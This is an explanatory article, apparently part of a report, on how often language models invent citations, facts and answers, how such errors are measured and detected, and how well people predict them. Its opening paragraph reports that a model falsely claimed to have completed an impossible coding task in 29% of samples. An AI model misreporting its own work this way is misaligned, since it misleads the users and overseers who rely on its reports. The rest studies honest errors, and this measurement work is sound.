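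Results from newer models are consistent with this. GPT-5 greatly reduced invented answers about missing images, but according to Hetzscholdt, an outside test found that its successor, GPT-5.5, falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. A low rate of invented answers about one kind of missing input therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of false claims about finished work. The two tests measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 got worse at noticing missing images.

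## Invented references in scientific papers and court filings

Invented references are among the easiest fabrications to detect, because readers can check whether the cited work exists. Researchers have counted a steep rise in invented references in scientific papers up to 2025, but in tests, the newest models rarely invent any. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things at different times.

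### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three servers that post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law).

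The researchers looked for references whose titles don't exist. A program first searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, allowing for small differences in spelling, and found 95.1% of them. The other 4.9%, more than five million references, included many false alarms. Manual checks showed that these were usually references to non-academic sources or titles that the program had extracted badly. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and then to extract the remaining titles again, which cut it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference as real if they found a clear match or several papers had cited a work with the same title.

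Some references to real works still fail all these checks. Papers written before ChatGPT also had unmatched references, and the share of references that were unmatched stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat that earlier share as the normal level of error and count only the excess as invented. In a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented. This method estimates the total but does not show which unmatched references were invented.

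The table shows their estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

For all of 2025, they estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections. This number is imprecise because it assumes that the trend continued for the last four months of the year, and because the PubMed Central figures come from a 10% sample of recent papers.

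The true number is probably higher, because the method checks only titles. It would have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's error of crediting a real paper to Andrej Karpathy, for example. An invented reference can also pass if several papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that appear in other papers' reference lists but don't lead to a real publication.

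Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would push the estimate up. Even so, language models appear to be the main cause. Invented references are more common in arXiv fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs.

### Which papers contain them

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some, but no more than 10%, of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think authors ask a model for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and use some without checking them all. A reader who looks up two or three references in such a paper will probably find that they exist.

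Invented references are more common in computer science and the social sciences, in papers by small teams, and among less experienced researchers. On arXiv, the last authors of papers with unmatched references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors of similar papers without them. By 2025 they had largely caught up in output.

Many authors named in invented references don't exist either. Those who do exist tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in real references from the same field and month. This fits the evidence that models produce names strongly associated with a subject.

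Moderation and peer review catch few of these errors. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through moderation. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had fewer invented references and those in the bottom tenth had more, but there was no consistent pattern in between.

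### From a chatbot to a fine

Invented references are rarer in court filings than in scientific papers, but their consequences are easier to trace. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, runs *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It therefore omits inventions that no court noticed. The database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By November 23 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

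The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and contained invented quotations.

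When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, and they contained more false citations. Asking a chatbot for the text of a case it has invented doesn't verify that the case exists, because the invented name is now part of the prompt and a matching decision is a likely continuation.

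In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and fined them partly because they had defended the false citations instead of correcting them.

People who file invented material have most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but a lawyer can also pick up an invented case from an internet search. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent precedent, which the newspaper understood to have come from an AI answer generated during a search. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which adds that most such errors in court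 that year came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves.

The number of court cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The 117 cases logged so far in the fourth quarter cover less than eight weeks, which is too short a period to reveal much about the trend. Lawyers may also have become more careful, and the counts alone don't show how much each cause contributed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't consider the total large, "all things considered".

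### Testing old findings on new models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They repeated each experiment on a panel of models, 20 in all, from eight developers and released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date and used it to estimate the size of the effect on September 30, 2026. They then compared this with the original paper:

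$$e=\frac{\text{estimated effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding "expired" if $e$ is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, errors in niche subjects |
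| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly findings about preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models preferring their own output when they act as judges |

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of 18% for GPT-4. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these models rarely invent citations. Turner's commentary on the work, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), describes the rate for the best current models as at or near zero.

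However, a finding can count as "expired" before errors are near zero. If the effect is the share of fake citations, the finding expires once that share falls to 11%, a fifth of 55%. A list of 20 references would still contain about two invented ones. The verdict also describes the trend across models, and Queen and Zou note that some models still invent citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, found that improvement depends on the provider. The subject probably matters too, because errors in niche subjects have weakened but not expired.

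### Why the total can rise while the rate falls

The number of invented references in print depends on three quantities:

$$\text{invented references in print}=\text{references generated}\times\text{share invented}\times\text{share of those that nobody removes}$$

The number of invented references can rise even as each reference becomes less likely to be invented. Suppose people took a million references a year from models and half were invented, for a total of 500,000. If the share invented then fell to 2% while use grew to 50 million references a year, the total would double to one million. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured all three quantities for scientific papers.

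The dates also explain part of the difference. The audit ends in August 2025, before the release of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and some papers posted that month would have contained references generated months earlier. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of the rise leveling off, but their data can't show whether it has since. The fall in court cases during 2026 would fit a later improvement.

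Some people may also have kept using older models, but it is hard to tell how many. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports that most AI traffic in data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, goes to models less than two months old. But Vercel's customers are mostly software teams, whose habits may differ from those of a student or someone preparing their own court case. Gabashvili found that 68.7% of the comparative studies published in 2026 tested models at least a year old, so a newly published fabrication rate may be for a model that few people still use.

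The last quantity, the share of invented references that nobody removes, depends on whether users check. Comparing citations from several models can help. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 95.6% of the citations that at least three models agreed on were accurate, compared with 16.5% of all citations. Models are less likely to invent the same title independently than to have memorized the same real one. However, requiring agreement will tend to discard real but obscure papers that only one model has memorized.

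The same audit found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them, and concluded that asking for citations leads models to invent them. This is useful to people writing prompts, but an answer without citations can still contain invented facts, and readers have fewer ways to find them.

### What a fabrication rate measures

Published fabrication rates for the same model can differ widely because studies divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

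| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Abstained | 53 | 2 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 2% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it tried to answer | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 3.6% | 80% |

The last row is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in areas including law, health and software engineering. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right one. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. The rate doesn't measure how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

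According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. It is a very small model, so its rate is probably low because it often abstains.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score doesn't penalize abstentions, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, would then be about 57%. The most accurate model on the benchmark is therefore far from the best at abstaining, which is consistent with the argument that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing.

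Scores have improved quickly. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. The highest accuracy has since risen to 79%, and an easier test can't explain the rise, because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Hallucination rates from before and after the change are harder to compare, because removing questions changes which ones a model is likely to miss.

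### The effect of web search

AA-Omniscience tests recall, but many users have a model that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without search. Its benchmark starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another model adds two follow-up questions to each. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web and reads the full text of sources to check whether they support the claims, so an answer can fail even if it cites a real source.

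Claude Opus 4.5 did best on HalluHard, with a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 38.2% with search. These rates can't be compared with the 4% on AA-Omniscience, because HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, longer conversations and a stricter definition of an error. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

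In HalluHard, search halved the error rate for the same model on the same questions, but many errors remained. A model can find a real document and still describe it incorrectly. A 2025 study by Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialized legal tools that retrieve documents before answering.

### Real references that don't support the claim

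A program can look up a title in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to read the paper and understand the claim to tell whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think citations of real papers that don't support the claim are more common than invented titles, but their audit doesn't count them.

Researchers often ask a language model whether anyone has already studied a question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra about 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a separate judgment, the model correctly classed 98% of them as unstudied, but its ordinary answers plainly said so only 8% of the time. Those answers cited related papers and overstated what those papers had established, so an open question sounded partly answered. All six leading systems in the study had a gap between these two rates,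 ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points.

Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could usually judge the questions correctly. They also recognized most of the overstatements when separately asked to check the full text of the cited papers. When Zyskind supplied papers that answered a question, the models identified it as studied in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

Better models may not solve this problem on their own. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made more accurate judgments, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. Zyskind had a program assemble a fixed answer from the model's separate judgment and its checks of each cited paper. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly reported an open question from 8% to 95%.

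## Contract questions on which a model is consistently wrong

A distribution agreement requires the distributor to report any unauthorized use of the "Trademarks", which it defines elsewhere as only the names in Exhibit A. Another company starts using a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, so the distributor has no duty to report it. A language model that receives only the reporting clause answers that the duty applies, because the clause seems to cover the similar name in the usual sense of "trademarks". Wu and Xiao built thousands of such questions to test whether a model's own output gives any warning of these errors.

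The situation is common because many systems give a model only a few passages found by a search, rather than the whole document. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, the passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

### Familiar words with new meanings

All the questions are multiple choice with four options. One set uses invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The others come from CUAD (a public collection of 510 commercial contracts), the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, and DeepSeek Flash (V4 and V4.1).

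Wu and Xiao first checked whether the models can apply a new meaning given in the prompt. On 1,244 questions written by people, GPT-5.6 Terra did so 95.0% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 99.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. So when the two OpenAI models fail on the other questions, it is probably because the prompt doesn't include the definition.

The researchers decided in advance which words in the invented vocabularies would be common words with a new meaning, which would be made up, and which would keep their usual meaning. The table shows how often two models were wrong when they weren't given the definitions. The last two columns cover a larger set of 761 questions, which DeepSeek V4 Flash answered once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 1.

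| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong | DeepSeek's errors repeated in all ten samples | DeepSeek's errors left by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% | 44% | 65% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 30% | 58% |
| Usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% | 33% | 43% |

Made-up words caused fewer errors than common words with new meanings, even though made-up words are the rarest. A made-up word is a sign that some information is missing, but "Trademarks" appears to need no explanation.

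DeepSeek V4 Flash's first answer was wrong on 229 of the 761 questions. On 93 of those 229 (41%), all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, so these errors are stable. Taking the most common of the ten answers still gave wrong answers to 142 questions. Wu and Xiao ran this test only on the invented vocabularies, so the share of errors that are stable in real contracts is unknown.

On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples were right, which makes the benefit of voting uncertain. If the model outputs only a letter, its wrong answer at temperature zero is the most probable option. The right option then has a probability of at most 50%, and ten right samples in a row should occur less than 0.1% of the time. The two runs probably differed in something besides temperature, such as the prompt or the amount of reasoning, and that difference may account for some of the errors that voting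 appeared to correct.

### What the definition repairs

Wu and Xiao then added the source's own definition to each question.

| Question set and model | Right without definition | Right with definition | Errors fixed | Right answers lost | Answer keys confirmed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.9% | 96.6% | 209 | 6 | 18 |
| Contracts, GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.7% | 84.0% | 163 | 83 | 13 |
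| Reddit glossaries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.7% | 93.2% | 243 | 9 | 3 |
| Exchange documentation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.2% | 94.0% | 70 | 3 | 5 |

The definition has to come from the document. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own definitions for the invented vocabularies, 86 wrong answers became right, but 79 right answers became wrong.

In the contracts, about half of the errors remained. A definition in a contract may refer to another part of the document, and in one case the answer depended on an exhibit that had been blacked out. On a separate set of 671 contract questions written around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77% to 98%.

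The study's main weakness is its answer keys. A language model drafted them, so Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. The last column of the table counts the keys that both models confirmed. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because the two models had disagreed, and found 14 invalid or insufficiently supported by the source.

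A faulty answer key can look exactly like a stable error, because any model that answers correctly is marked wrong every time. Removing the 14 faulty questions hardly changed the results, but nobody has checked most of the others. The invented vocabularies provide the best evidence, because both models confirmed 18 of 20 keys and the question writer had not seen the definitions. Some of the right options shared words with the definition, which could have revealed the answer, but accuracy still rose from 62% to 91% on 180 questions without this clue.

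The study doesn't show how often such errors affect real users. On a public test of how well models find clauses in contracts, adding definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points.

### Three signals in a model's own output

If the model's output showed which answers were doubtful, a system could look up definitions for only those answers. The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence, which the user gets by asking how likely its answer is to be right, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.

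Another signal is agreement between samples. The user asks the model the same question several times and counts how many answers match the most common one. This works well for multiple choice but not for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers.

Semantic entropy solves that problem by grouping answers by meaning. In the method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

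$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 0.35+0.36+0.32=1.03$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give $-1\times\ln 1=0$, whether the answer is right or wrong.

This simpler version of the formula needs only the text of the answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

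### Where these signals work

Semantic entropy works well on errors that change from one attempt to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all now old, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The researchers said the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

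In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question from four models and separated errors that always had the same meaning from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

The AUROC scores are low because a wrong answer that never changes has an entropy of 0, which is never higher than a right answer's. If 60% of right answers also have an entropy of 0 and the rest have more, the AUROC is half of 60%, or 0.30, because each tie counts as half.

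Tan and colleagues also found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy may therefore detect a smaller share of errors as models improve.

High agreement among a model's answers can be misleading on hard questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers, 50 per question. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA science questions it received, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent. Agreement still correlated with correctness in every condition (0.20 to 0.59). In a comparison on 50 questions, neither agreement nor stated confidence was clearly better at predicting correctness. A smaller check on three Claude models from 2025 and 2026 pointed to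 the same overconfidence.

Models also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented things, recent events, obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Scores combining restraint and calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale of 0 to 1. Models that held back more often did not reliably have better calibrated confidence, though 14 models are too few to be sure.

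In long answers, semantic entropy is a weaker sign of invention after the first invented claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that it was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as common. This fits the evidence that a model keeps its later claims consistent with what it has already written.

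### Hesitation and confident error

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used two small models to test 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. To sort the questions a model got wrong, they reworded them and varied the instructions and sampling settings. The model answered some questions correctly in at least one version. It never answered others correctly, but expressed doubt in at least one version. On the rest, it was wrong and confident every time. Kim and colleagues call this last kind "confabulation", although Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that vary.

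When the versions included an invitation to say "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed confident throughout fell from 36% to 4%. But the seven methods based on uncertainty, which differed widely, missed on average half of the remaining confident errors, compared with 31% of the cases in which the model had expressed doubt. A method can therefore get a good overall score largely by flagging answers that already sound doubtful.

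A missing definition is an especially hard case. Suppose two contracts have the same reporting clause, but one defines "Trademarks" narrowly and the other uses the word in its ordinary sense. A model that receives only the clause has the same input in both cases, so its answers, stated confidence and internal signals follow the same distribution, although the usual reading is right for only one contract. Nothing computed from them can distinguish the two contracts. A better model could only use general clues, such as the fact that contracts usually define their capitalized words.

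Wu and Xiao's measurements fit this argument. For common words with new meanings, disagreement between DeepSeek V4 Flash's samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56, and low stated confidence did so with 0.46. For made-up words, the figures were 0.64 and 0.72. They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions, the confidence score had an AUROC of 0.64 without the definition and 0.87 with it. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the higher AUROC doesn't prove that Jev's confidence became better calibrated.

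Another approach is to predict errors from the question, before the model answers. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used the probability a model assigns to each word of the input to predict when it would misread idioms and metaphors. The method beat simpler measures, especially for small models. It would probably not help with the reporting clause, where "Trademarks" is an expected word.

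Developers can find risky questions while testing a system. Wu and Xiao gave a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, the contract questions without the definitions, and scored a question as riskier the less probability the model assigned to the right option. The 23% of questions with the highest risk scores accounted for an estimated 66% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors. Calculating the score requires the answer key, so this method can't flag errors in live use.

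### Asking a different model

If one model repeats its error, a user might ask another. This helps only if the two models fail on different questions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their error rates and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the chance that both are wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

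If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both would be wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong 2.5% of the time, five times as often.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Choosing two models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

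They also propose presenting the model with both a claim and its opposite, a check that needs no answer key. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. However, a model that consistently applies the usual meaning of "Trademarks" would accept one and reject the other, and so pass the check.

Studies disagree about how often models share errors. In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors of another, but they used a stricter count that required both models to repeat the same error. Their questions also tested trivia and science, where each model may lack different facts, whereas a definition missing from an invented vocabulary is unavailable to every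 model.

Shared errors can make a majority vote among models less accurate than the best single model. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

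### What abstaining can guarantee

Abstaining whenever a system's confidence score is below a threshold removes only the errors with low scores. If DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered only when all ten samples agreed, all 93 stable errors would have remained.

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that mathematically guarantees how often the output will include the right answer. For example, the method can use 99 calibration questions with known answers. It gives each right answer a score, which is higher the less plausible the model finds that answer, and uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, the system outputs every answer that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question resembles the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 places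 at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the output includes the right answer.

The output can contain several answers, and for the trademark question it might include both "yes" and "no", which is little help to the distributor. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that instead gives one answer or abstains, and limits the error rate among the answers it gives.

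Such a guarantee can limit errors as a share of all questions or only of the questions answered. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier method limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. A system that abstains on most questions can stay within this limit even if half of its answers are wrong. Limiting the error rate among the answers given is more useful, but it may be impossible without abstaining on everything. For example, if a tenth of the answers are wrong at every confidence level, no confidence threshold can lower the error rate to 5%.

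All these guarantees assume that new questions follow the same distribution as the calibration questions. If they don't, the output may contain the right answer less often than guaranteed, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains. Changing how the model runs can also break the guarantee, even when the trained model and the kind of question stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models with a target of 90%. The output contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When only the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

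*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also only an average over all questions. Like test accuracy, it can hide poor results on one group. If a tenth of the calibration questions use redefined words, a system's output could include the right answer for 95% of the ordinary questions but only 45% of those with redefined words, and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately on questions with redefined words could give them their own guarantee. But someone would first have to identify the redefined words in each document, and could then simply give the model their definitions.

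## People asked to predict what a model will get wrong

Users may hope that experience with a model will help them predict its errors when the model's own confidence gives no warning. Most experiments that test this used models from 2024 or earlier. They found that people often expect right answers where a model fails, and are only slightly better than chance at recognizing a wrong answer when they see one.

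### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question before relying on it, so people try a few and generalize. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalize. In an online survey, each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks.

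For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did change their estimate, they sometimes made an inference that works for humans but not for models. After seeing a correct answer to an economics calculation, participants became more confident that the model could do plain arithmetic. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one soccer player correctly through a series of position swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

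Such misjudgments can make a better model worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A's user learns its limits, asks it only arithmetic questions, and gets only right answers. B's user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. A third of B's answers are then wrong, even though B can answer every question that A can.

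To compare real models, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey data to estimate people's belief $b$ that a model would get a question right. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, each question earns

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

The total is then divided by the highest total possible for that model. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily errors count. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever a right answer seems more likely than not, and 99 suits a user who wants to be 99% sure first.

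GPT-4 had the best score of eight models when $\alpha$ was 1 (0.569, compared with 0.466 for the weakest, Alpaca 7B), but the worst when $\alpha$ was 99 (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca). Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes matter a lot, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the higher weight, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so the two models differ by about one percentage point of doubt. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, that difference could be due to chance. The score also doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes, because it is relative to each model's own maximum. The evidence is stronger that people would have given every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. But the survey didn't name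 any model, so participants could not draw on experience with a particular one.

### No safe level of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users can rely on language models for easy questions. It covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and extracting or rearranging information. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They rated a question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, had a difficulty of 35 out of 100.

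Models did better on questions that people find easier, so difficulty helps predict average accuracy. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was nearly error-free only on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

Early models often gave no usable answer, so users could at least see that they had failed. Post-training replaced many of these non-answers with plausible but wrong answers. In a separate study, people asked to judge models' outputs frequently accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as hard. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models made few errors and people caught most of them.

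None of the 32 models used tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of similar failures in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these don't show how common the failures are. Errors may be easier to anticipate in newer models, at least within a narrow subject. In September 2026, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reported nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required probability calculations or knowledge that is still changing, so a geneticist would know which kinds of answers to check.

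### Why experience with people misleads

People tend to learn easier skills before harder ones. Someone who can solve calculus problems has almost certainly learned to add, so a right answer to a hard question is good evidence that they can answer easier ones. A model doesn't learn in that order. Its accuracy depends on its training text, how words split into tokens, and which outputs training rewarded. These don't have to match what people find difficult, so a model that writes good essays could miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

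Fluency misleads people in a similar way. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes a hypothetical doctor who has never encountered a body and has learned only how a diagnosis typically sounds, from millions of patient reports. Human doctors usually learn medical vocabulary along with medical skill, so patients can reasonably treat the vocabulary as a sign of the skill. But a language model can use the same vocabulary in a diagnosis it has made up.

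In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's explanations whether its answers are right. The 301 participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares their estimates with the probabilities the model assigned internally, which the participants could not see. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

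| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
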